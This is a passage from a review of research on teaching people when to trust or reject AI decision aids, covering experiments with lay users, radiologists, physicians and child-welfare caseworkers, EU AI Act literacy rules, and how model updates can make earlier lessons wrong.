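The "advice" in the last two rows of the table was a region's rule and description, shown on screen whenever a picture fell into that region. It didn't improve on the full lesson, and people took longer with it. A trained user presumably gains little from rereading a rule, and has to spend time reconciling it with the picture, the aid's answer and the confidence score.

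The card at the start could also have been more useful. It gave the aid's accuracy as 86% on pictures with no traffic lights and 62% on pictures with one to four. Users couldn't apply these figures because they didn't know whether a picture had a traffic light until they had solved the task. The figures for daytime pictures or pictures without cars were easier to use.

### The MMLU experiment and its null result

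The other experiment used Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a large collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The aid was the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers deliberately included subjects in which the model did much better or much worse than average. The lesson covered seven regions, and each participant then answered 15 questions.

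This lesson had no effect on accuracy. People using the aid answered 75.0% of questions correctly without a lesson and 74.4% after the lesson. The aid alone got 72.9% and people alone 52.8%. Advice on each question without a lesson seemed to lower accuracy to 69.8% and add six seconds per question, but the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.10).

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result. People could answer far fewer questions than the aid could. The aid's explanations also sometimes showed that it could not answer a question, so even users without a lesson could recognise some of its failures.

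Stringham and colleagues looked for other reasons. They first checked whether there had been any patterns worth teaching, and found that there were. In the health questions, two subjects passed the study's threshold of one wrong answer in three, and together accounted for 36.7% of the errors. In mathematics, every subject passed the threshold.

They then tested how well different methods could find and describe such patterns automatically. A language model rated how closely each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method from the 2023 study scored 2.4 on mathematics and 2.7 on health. Simply giving a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common scored 4.5 on mathematics and 3.5 on health. According to the researchers, even a description rated 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead, so the 2023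 method's low scores were a serious weakness.

Poor descriptions can't be the whole explanation, though. In Stringham and colleagues' small user study, most people seemed to get better at predicting when the AI would fail after learning from the same automatically written descriptions. Both results would make sense if people had learned when to distrust the AI but couldn't answer those questions themselves. Someone who rejects a wrong answer about statistics and then guesses among the remaining three options will usually be wrong again.

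The most informative next experiment would give the MMLU lesson to people who know the subjects well. If their accuracy rose, the lesson was good enough and the original participants lacked the knowledge to benefit from it. If it didn't, the descriptions or the on-screen explanations would be more likely causes of the original result.

### Do people generalise from an example as the model assumes?

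The algorithms in both Mozannar studies assume that cases with similar embeddings also seem similar to people. Someone who sees the aid fail on a question about a film would then expect it to fail on other film questions. But the learner might instead attribute the failure to the question's length, or to the fact that it asked for a date.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

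For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This fits the assumption that an example affects only similar cases, but it also means that a failure case may teach nothing beyond itself unless the lesson points out what it has in common with other cases. When people did change their estimate, they did so fairly predictably, and a program trained on their judgements could forecast which pairs would have an effect. A selection algorithm could use such a program to measure similarity, instead of embeddings that nobody has compared with human judgement.

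People's generalisations can also be wrong. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary language models. One can do only arithmetic, and the other can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Users learn that the first model is good only at arithmetic, so they give it just those 100 questions, and it answers all of them correctly. They assume that the second is good at all mathematics, so they give it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong, although it can do everything the first can. The survey data suggest that this happens with real systems. When mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because a few good answers make people overconfident.

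*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) instead models learners as people who update their beliefs about the AI with each example. Its method picks the examples that should bring those beliefs closest to the truth. In its experiment, people predicted how an AI would classify pictures, for instance as a barn or a flagpole. Without examples, they expected the AI to answer as they would. The selected examples weakened this expectation and made their predictions more accurate.

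Examples showing whole pictures helped people predict the AI's correct answers in unfamiliar categories, while examples highlighting parts of pictures helped them detect its errors in familiar ones. Failure cases may therefore need more detail about what in the picture led to the mistake.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag used simulated learners to test which of their assumptions matter most. With 30 examples and full information about the learner, accuracy was 6.4 points below what perfect choices would achieve. The gap was almost the same (6.9 points) when the algorithm had no information about the learner's initial habit. It grew to 9.7 points when learners generalised too widely or too narrowly from each example, and to 13.5 points when the algorithm had no information about which cases the learner could solve. Without any examples, the gap was 16.7 points. The algorithm can work with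 a rough estimate of the user's ability, but without one it loses most of its advantage.

### When the user's skill changes

The 2021 method also assumes that users' skill stays the same while they learn about the aid. This may be reasonable for experts with decades of experience, but the hotel-review tutorials improved people's own ability to spot fakes. Using an aid can also change how well people judge themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people who worked with the original AI had a smaller mismatch between their confidence and their accuracy in the third phase (0.041) than in the first (0.063). The mismatch didn't fall in the other two conditions, one of which used a recalibrated AI.

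An algorithm that ignores such changes may skip a valuable example. Suppose the user in the selection step could at first solve only one of the five type B cases, the same number as the aid. The algorithm would assign no value to teaching the user to answer these cases alone, because the user and the aid would each make four errors. But if practice would enable the user to solve four of the cases, the lesson would eventually prevent three errors.

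*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of trade-off mathematically. In the model, an algorithm chooses which facts a person should consider, and the person then makes a prediction. In one example, a doctor can use three medical tests. The first is the most informative, but the doctor greatly overestimates its importance. The doctor understands the second test perfectly and the third fairly well.

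For a single patient, the algorithm should recommend only the second and third tests, which give an average squared error of 0.0925. Using all three would give 0.2525, because the doctor would misread the first. But if the doctor learns the true importance of a test after using it once, using all three tests reduces the error to zero for every later patient. With only two, the error falls only to 0.09, because the doctor never learns to use the first test, which is the best one. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2525 with all three tests and 0.2725 with only two, so teaching the doctor gives a lower total by the third patient.

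Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative facts when the person learns faster or when future decisions count for more. Their analysis covers which information to show, not which teaching cases to choose, and it mostly assumes that the algorithm has a correct model of how the person thinks and learns. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) is a related theoretical study of how hard it is for someone making repeated decisions to learn how best to use an AI's advice.

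Mistakes during practice do no damage, so a tutorial can include cases that users will get wrong at first. It can then measure their unaided accuracy again and choose the next examples to fit their current ability.

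## Training clinicians, caseworkers and other professionals

Students and online workers took most of the lessons described so far. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers. A doctor or social worker knows more about the task than a lay person, often has information that the aid lacks, and may be held responsible for the outcome. So a lesson that works for online workers may not work for professionals.

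### How much expertise protects people

Some of the clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the mammograms correctly:

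| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group lost 37 points. Every group saw only successes in the ten opening cases, which in effect served as training, so the experiment can't show whether an early failure would have made the radiologists more careful, as it did for the engineering students in Berlin.

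A simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more medical training protected against overreliance, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If junior residents accepted half of the wrong AI estimates, this ratio would mean that senior residents accepted about 8%. Because the simulation included so few residents, the real difference could be much smaller.

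Experts can also perform worse by rejecting good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. The novices followed the AI more often and were more accurate overall, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

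The two groups may therefore need different tutorials. Novices probably need more practice rejecting wrong advice, while specialists may gain more from cases where the aid was right and other specialists were wrong.

### What pathologists wanted to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues asked 21 pathologists what an introduction to an AI should contain. They interviewed the pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer.

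Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's known strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its "point of view". They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague grades borderline tumours strictly can allow for it.

A list of errors would leave out an AI's tendency to grade strictly or leniently. An AI trained on the grades of unusually strict experts, for example, will give many borderline tumours the higher grade, but learners can't simply be told that these grades are wrong, because experts disagree about such tumours. A tutorial could show several borderline slides with the AI's grade next to those of five pathologists, so that learners see whether the AI tends to grade higher or lower than the pathologists.

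In *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about an AI for stroke rehabilitation. The participants wanted benchmark figures, an account of the practical benefits, and a chance to try the system themselves.

Neither set of interviews shows that the requested information improves decisions, and people's preferences can be a poor guide to what does. In the hotel-review experiment, the tutorial that participants liked best made them no more accurate than the other tutorials did.

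### Information that the model lacks

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-maltreatment hotline have used a computed risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool. They also wanted to know whether a child was in danger now, but the model predicted much later events that serve as indirect signs of risk.

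Social workers who tried out a model for *Sibyl* (2021) had similar trouble with its score, which ran from 1 to 20 and reflected how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. One team said it had not known "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it".

In a hypothetical case, a family's score corresponds to a 10% chance that a child will be removed from the home within two years. If the caller says that a toddler is alone in the house, the worker should act at once, however accurate the 10% is, because the score doesn't measure whether the child is in danger tonight.

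If the caller says instead that a violent partner moved in last week, the worker should raise the estimate. If such news is four times as common in families where a removal follows as in families where none does, the odds of removal rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 31%. But if the caller mentions a parent's old conviction, and the model has already taken it from the county's records, the worker should not raise the estimate, because that would count the conviction twice. Professionals therefore need to learn which facts the aid already uses, as well as where it fails.

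Kawakami and colleagues sketched two exercises for such workers in 2022. In the first, workers see the model's score, decide real past cases, and get immediate feedback. In the second, they guess the score and learn how close they were. Guessing should be a good way to learn which facts the model takes into account.

The group then tested training in a randomised online experiment, *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023). Novices made a quick series of practice decisions about child-maltreatment reports, with an AI's help and nothing at stake. The aim was to teach "critical use", or weighing a prediction against knowledge that only the person has. With practice, the novices began to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the stories in the case files, which the model did not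 have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

Resemblance to experienced workers is a more relevant measure for professional work than a quiz with an answer key, but experienced workers can be wrong. The researchers chose this kind of measure because the available outcomes don't clearly show whether a prediction was right. If an investigation leads to help for a family, the removal that the model predicted may never happen, and the prediction will look like a false alarm.

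Experienced workers may also differ from beginners in ways that aren't improvements. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* studied a real child-abuse hotline and found that less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely. Senior workers were far more likely to order an investigation, even after adjusting for the score and other features of the case. Novices who learned to imitate them might investigate more families without making better decisions.

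The field experiment *Better Together?* (2025) provides better evidence that social workers can use a risk score selectively. It compared teams that had access to the score with teams that did not. The teams with the score investigated no more of the highest-scoring children than the other teams did, but the children they chose to investigate were more vulnerable. The children with the top score of 20 whom they decided not to investigate later suffered only slightly more harm (0.1 standard deviations) than the average for the comparison group. The teams without the score missed some high-scoring children who came to significant harm. The experiment tested the effect of having the score but did not test a way of teaching people to use it.

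Practice cases should reflect how caseworkers read scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A tutorial that showed only very high and very low scores would not address this habit.

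Being held responsible for the outcome can also outweigh what workers learn in training. Kawakami (2022) lists organisational pressures and incentives among the things that shaped how workers used the Allegheny tool. Suppose a worker expects 20 times as much blame for ignoring a high score that proves right as for following one that proves wrong. To minimise blame, the worker should follow the score whenever it has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being right. Even a perfect understanding of when the score fails would then change few decisions. To change more of them, the worker's managers would have to treat reasonable decisions differently when they turn out badly.

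### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

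Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

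| | No inserted errors (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

If the whole loss occurred on the three cases with errors, the physicians chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the wrong advice.

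Physicians could still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation because all 60 of its physicians were also trained.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so the difference between the groups may exaggerate automation bias. Suppose the physicians could solve 62% of the cases alone, and correct advice raised this to 90%. The group with errors would then score 62% on the three affected cases even if its members rejected every wrong recommendation, because they had no correct advice on those cases. Some of the physicians probably followed the errors, but the published averages don't show how many.

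The course taught general AI literacy, and its listed topics don't include the kinds of case in which ChatGPT-4o tends to fail. A lesson on such cases might not have helped in this trial, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and didn't have to match them to the model's own weaknesses. The physicians could protect themselves only by checking the advice against their medical knowledge.

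The follow-up trial added warnings while physicians were making their decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again gave physicians six cases, three of them with inserted errors, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 physicians had training in AI. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

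The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These warnings gave the physicians new information about each case, whereas the on-screen advice in the traffic-light experiment only repeated rules that trained users had seen in the lesson.

The warnings depend on the other models detecting the error. These models may do this well when a researcher has altered a good recommendation, but badly when they all make the same mistake. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

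None of these trials had the design needed to show whether training protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. Such a trial would randomly assign physicians to a general course, a lesson on one tool's known failures, or no training. All of them would answer some cases without AI, and any wrong advice they received would be a mistake the tool had actually made.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses training through a requirement on AI literacy, which covers organisations that supply AI systems and those that use them at work. The requirement has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 made it less demanding. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but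 don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

The Act has more specific rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some tools for estimating whether someone will reoffend and the AI in many medical devices. Suppliers will have to provide instructions for use that state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances can affect its accuracy. They will also have to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use one will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

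As of December 2026, these duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The duties start in 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

These duties don't require worked examples, failure cases or a test of whether users can recognise wrong advice. A hospital that put all its doctors through the 20-hour course from the Pakistani trial would probably satisfy the literacy duty, but it would have no evidence that the course made them better at rejecting wrong advice. The rule about instructions for use may eventually help more, because it will give lesson writers a list of known weaknesses to start from.

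### Time, verified failures and suppliers' incentives

Training takes staff away from their work. For a hospital with 500 doctors, a 20-hour course takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's full-time work. A half-hour lesson on one tool takes 250 hours, but if every doctor used 20 tools, the lessons would take 5,000 hours. Hospitals would therefore have to limit lessons to the tools whose errors do the most damage and are hardest to notice.

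Doctors also need time to apply what they have learned. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many doctors have for a patient. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check. A lesson should therefore include the quickest reliable check for each kind of error, such as one measurement or one question to the patient.

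Verified failures are scarce, especially for accurate aids. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, and a tenth of those errors are the kind a lesson should cover. Finding 20 examples then takes about 4,000 cases with known outcomes. If a hospital learns the true diagnosis in only a quarter of cases, it has to collect about 16,000.

The examples an organisation finds may also be unrepresentative. Doctors usually take a tissue sample when a scan looks suspicious, so the hospital soon learns about false alarms. It may not learn about a missed tumour for years, or at all if the patient moves away. In child welfare, a prediction about the next two years takes two years to check.

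Suppliers could pool cases from all their customers, but they have little reason to publish the failures. Competitors could use published failures in their sales pitches, and injured patients could use them as evidence in lawsuits. Buyers may also prefer a product with no published failures, even though its supplier may have looked less hard for them. Hospitals could obtain failure cases by requiring them in purchasing contracts, or by sharing their own with each other.

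Someone must then turn the cases into guidelines on when to rely on the AI. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* points out that writing such guidelines requires experts in the subject, and that no standard method for doing so existed in 2021. These experts are often the same busy specialists who need the training.

Organisations could also test people on the job. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that check whether staff notice mistakes in AI advice, and discusses their use with healthcare professionals. These drills resemble the practice of inserting fictional weapons into airport X-ray scans to test screeners. They would take up some of doctors' limited time. But a drill can reuse a mistake that the aid really made, so a hospital with only a few verified failures could use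 each one many times.

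## When the system, the cases or the task change after training

A hospital can reuse a verified failure case in training only while its aid still makes that mistake. A lesson that was true during training can become false if the developer updates the model, the incoming cases change, or users apply the lesson to a task it didn't cover.

### When a more accurate model makes users worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose aid predicts with 95% accuracy whether a discharged patient will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor has no way of knowing this and continues to trust its advice on those patients.

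The earlier example of 1,000 cases shows how much an update can cost. The user is right on 70% of both common and rare cases, and has learned to follow the aid on common cases only. Suppose the developer can choose between two updates:

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy on 700 common cases | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Aid's accuracy on 300 rare cases | 45% | 95% | 60% |
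| Correct decisions if the user always follows the aid | 800 | 880 | 845 |
| Correct decisions if the user keeps to the old lesson | 875 | 805 | 875 |
| Correct decisions after a new lesson | 875 | 880 | 875 |

Update A makes the aid 8 points more accurate, but the trained user makes 70 fewer correct decisions and now does worse than an untrained user who follows all the advice. Update B improves the aid less but doesn't harm trained users. An organisation that can't retrain its staff should therefore choose Update B, although Update A is slightly better for staff who get a new lesson.

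Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

If Update A makes 70 new errors on common cases and none on rare ones, its score is 730/800, or 91%. Update B scores 100% if it makes no new errors. Update A's score is high even though all 70 new errors are on cases where the trained user follows the aid. The paper therefore also defines compatibility with a particular user's mental model. An update is compatible in this sense if it is still right on every case where the user trusts the aid and the old version was right.

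Compatibility prevents new harm, but users can still miss out on improvements. An update that was right on 95% of both common and rare cases could score 100% on compatibility. The trained user would make only 875 correct decisions, instead of the 950 they would make by always following the advice, because they would keep rejecting it on rare cases.

The researchers used their game about coloured shapes to test the effect of updates. The game lasted 150 rounds, and an update halfway through raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, an AI that had erred on all blue squares now erred only on small ones. These players scored higher than they would have without the update. For other players, the AI began to make errors on shapes it had got right before. These players scored lower than those whose AI had not improved.

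The game's rewards made this result more likely. Someone who knew exactly where the AI erred would earn 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the update could therefore add at most 15 cents to a person's earnings, while accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents. An incompatible update could still be worthwhile in a job where errors do little harm, or where people have years to relearn where the AI errs.

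Ordinary retraining can produce many new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The larger training set always improved the models' performance, but the new models were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right (the compatibility score). Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is a bigger change than many real updates, so these scores may be unusually low.

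Developers can reduce the problem during training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, *L*, which is large when it gives the right answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = *L* + λ*D*

*D* is the same loss, but counts only cases that the old version got right. With λ = 1, a new error counts twice as much in training as an old error that the new version fails to correct. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy more.

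*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this method to individual users. In a test on census data, with groups of people standing in for users, the personalized method improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 4% for some groups and 61% for another. Tailoring makes sense if each user works with a distinct set of cases, but a developer with thousands of customers may not want to maintain a version for each.

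### When the incoming cases change

The cases can also change while the aid stays the same. Suppose the old version of the aid is still in use, but the share of rare cases rises from 30% to 60%. The aid's overall accuracy then falls from 80% to 65%. A user who learned only the 80% average and always follows the aid would do better alone, while a user who follows it only on common cases and decides the rare ones alone gets 80% right. Users who learn which kinds of case the aid handles well are therefore better prepared for a change in the mix than users who learn only its average accuracy.

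They offer less protection against cases that are new in some other way. A skin-cancer classifier trained on photographs from a specialist camera may do badly on phone pictures, even though the disease looks the same to a doctor. Machine-learning researchers call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and right answers does not. A lesson from before the change can't include failures on phone pictures.

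*You'd Better Stop!* (Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, 2021) tested how people respond when cases differ from a model's training data. Participants relied on the model more for these cases than for familiar ones, although they should have relied on it less. Making people aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced their overreliance. Showing them charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

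One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases also feel harder to people, who then turn to the aid when it is least able to help. A short warning may work because people can read directly that the aid could be less accurate too, whereas they have to infer this from a chart.

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, compared short tutorials, interactive and non-interactive, on either machine learning in general or the specific model that participants would use. Among people who were good at the task, those who took an interactive tutorial about the specific model relied on it less where they could outperform it. None of the tutorials changed how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model.

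This fits the earlier finding that rejecting advice helps only when users have a better answer of their own. It also suggests that a general course on machine learning is a poor substitute for a lesson about one aid, even though the general course would stay current longer.

Experiments that use only familiar cases may miss these effects. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) argues that this usual design limits how well a person and an AI can perform together, because the AI performs best on cases like those it learned from. A test of a tutorial should therefore include some cases from a different place or period, with their results reported separately.

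### Carrying a lesson from one task to another

The designers of a readmission aid decide what it predicts, but users of a language model can choose a new task each time they type a question. They may learn something about the model that is true for one task and wrongly apply it to another.

A few examples are weak evidence even about a single task. A model that answers 80% of one kind of question correctly will get five in a row correct about a third of the time. A user who sees those five correct answers may conclude that the model is reliable on such questions, and then assume the same about questions that seem easier.

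Vafa and colleagues show how the second step goes wrong, with examples from Llama-2, a language model released in 2023. In one, people saw it solve an economics problem about income and saving, and became more confident that it could do a sum with brackets, which it got wrong. In another, it kept track of football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question. Such inferences would usually be safe for a person, since someone who can solve the economics problem can probably add and subtract.

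Using a program trained on people's judgements, the researchers also estimated that a wrong answer changes what someone expects of the model on another question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one pair of questions, a right answer to an easy question about colour barely changed expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. A failure case in a tutorial may therefore make learners doubt the model on tasks it does well.

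The researchers then compared people's expectations with the real answers of eight models. On a scale from 0 to 1, expectations fitted GPT-4 best (0.57) when right and wrong answers counted equally. For a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and the small model Alpaca scored highest (0.392). That gap is small, and the scores use predictions of what people would believe, not their actual decisions. But the ranking shows that a model can improve at answering questions without becoming easier to judge.

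Current models make far fewer elementary mistakes than earlier ones did. Users are spared many surprises, but they also have fewer chances to see a failure before an important one. To limit false inferences, a lesson could pair two questions that look equally hard to a person, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong. The lesson could also list the tasks it does not cover.

### Training people to judge a language model's answers

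Few experiments have tested training of this kind, and the results are mostly discouraging. The MMLU lesson did not improve accuracy, and wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course. Participants in Stringham and colleagues' study became better at anticipating errors, but the study had no control group.

In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants who saw explanations written by a language model during a training phase later judged 40% of cases correctly, compared with 36% for participants without this training. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups. Among the trained participants, judgements with a confidence rating of 3 were right 48% of the time, but those with a rating of 4 were right only 35% of the time. The training did not significantly change how well confidence matched accuracy.

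Other recent experiments did not train anyone but suggest what a lesson should contain. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put different kinds of error into a model's written reasoning. The researchers counted how often people failed to notice the error and still reported high trust in the model or high agreement with its verdict:

| Error in the reasoning | When the model's verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
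|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 42% | 35% |
| A contradiction | 11% | 14% |
| An invented statement | 9% | 12% |

The figures for wrong verdicts matter most, because trusting a right verdict does no harm even if the reasoning is flawed. Omissions misled people two to three times as often as the other errors, probably because readers see nothing on the screen that looks wrong. Hallucinations, or invented statements, are the most familiar failure of language models and an obvious choice for a tutorial, but learners also need practice with answers that leave out an important fact even though every sentence is true. They could list what such an answer should mention before reading it.

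*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those a user judges correct. If someone accepts six answers and two are wrong, their false trust is 33%. Participants each judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only arguments for the answer, and lowest when it gave arguments both for and against.

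Users could learn to ask for the arguments against an answer themselves, and this habit would still make sense with a new model or a different task. Researchers who measure false trust also need to report how many right answers people reject, because a user who accepts one right answer and rejects everything else has a false trust of zero.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice and found that they reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. The changes were a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that did not state the answer outright. Participants answered each question alone, saw the advice and answered again. In some situations, they became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

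Everyday experience seems to teach people something about when to be careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people in which hallucinations did not make them distrust language models in general. Their trust depended on the situation, including the risk and how much they knew about the subject. But the findings rely on self-reports, and the study did not measure whether people caught more errors.

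### How quickly a lesson goes out of date

How long a lesson stays useful depends partly on how long it takes to write. Linja took almost six weeks to get from a first look at Tesla's software to a finished lesson. If a developer replaces its model every two months, and an author spends six weeks writing a lesson, starting on the day the model comes out, the lesson will be up to date for less than three weeks.

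A new release does not make a lesson false for people who keep using the old model. A hospital that stays with one version for a year can plan a new lesson for the day it switches. The problem is worse for people who use a chatbot through a website, because the company may change the model without asking them.

Improvements can also make old warnings unnecessary. Stringham and colleagues found fewer weak skills worth teaching users about for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so users who kept using the older model's list of weak skills would waste time checking answers that had become reliable.

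As models improve, lesson writers also have to check whether their failure cases are really failures, because the mistake may be in the answer key. Suppose 2% of the key's answers are wrong, and the model's errors are unrelated to the key's. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, about 8% of its apparent failures are mistakes in the key. If the model is wrong on 2%, about half are. A tutorial that used unchecked cases would teach learners to reject right answers. Lesson writers should ask a second expert to solve each case without seeing either answer, or at least to compare the model's reasoning with the key's.

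### Testing the lesson again

The most direct remedy is to test each new version on a stored set of cases with known answers before releasing it to users. This takes little work once the cases exist. In the example, the author would check whether the aid is still worse than the user on rare cases and better on common ones.

The cases that users were taught are safe need the most testing, because users have stopped checking them. Update A raised the error rate on common cases from 5% to 15%. If the author tests 40 common cases and investigates when the aid gets four or more wrong, the test will miss this change about 13% of the time. It will also raise a false alarm about 14% of the time when nothing has changed. With 200 cases, the author would expect about 10 errors from the old version and 30 from the new one, and would rarely confuse the two.

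A stored set of cases gradually stops resembling the incoming ones, and if the developer has trained the new version on the stored cases, it may do better on them than on other cases. The author should replace some of the stored cases regularly and keep the rest private.

If the retest shows a change, users need refresher cases that contradict the old rule. After Update A, these would be rare cases that the aid now gets right, with a statement that the old advice no longer applies. The players in Bansal and colleagues' game did adjust to an incompatible update after a while, which suggests that people can replace an old rule. But they learned the outcome of every round immediately. Doctors and social workers may wait months to learn how a case turned out, so a refresher would have to supply the outcomes.

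### How long users remember

Most of the experiments tested people soon after the lesson, so there is little evidence on how often they need a refresher. In the music-recommender study, people's understanding had not changed significantly after five days, but they were using the recommender throughout.

In the Berlin experiment that tested participants a week after training, the gaps in their training apparently still mattered. The experiment did not compare this delay with a shorter one, so it could not show how fast the effects of the training faded.

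The clearest sign of decline comes from the Leeds trial, where surgeons' results moved back towards their earlier levels after the trial ended and the regular feedback stopped. But this was a change in their diagnostic practice as a whole, so it can't show how long the surgeons remembered when to trust the computer.

Remembering a lesson for longer helps only while the lesson is true. Under Update A, users who have forgotten the rule about rare cases will lose nothing and may do better than those who remember it. A study of retention should therefore measure both whether users still apply a rule after several months and how quickly they give it up when they learn that it has changed.

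### Teaching users to test the system themselves

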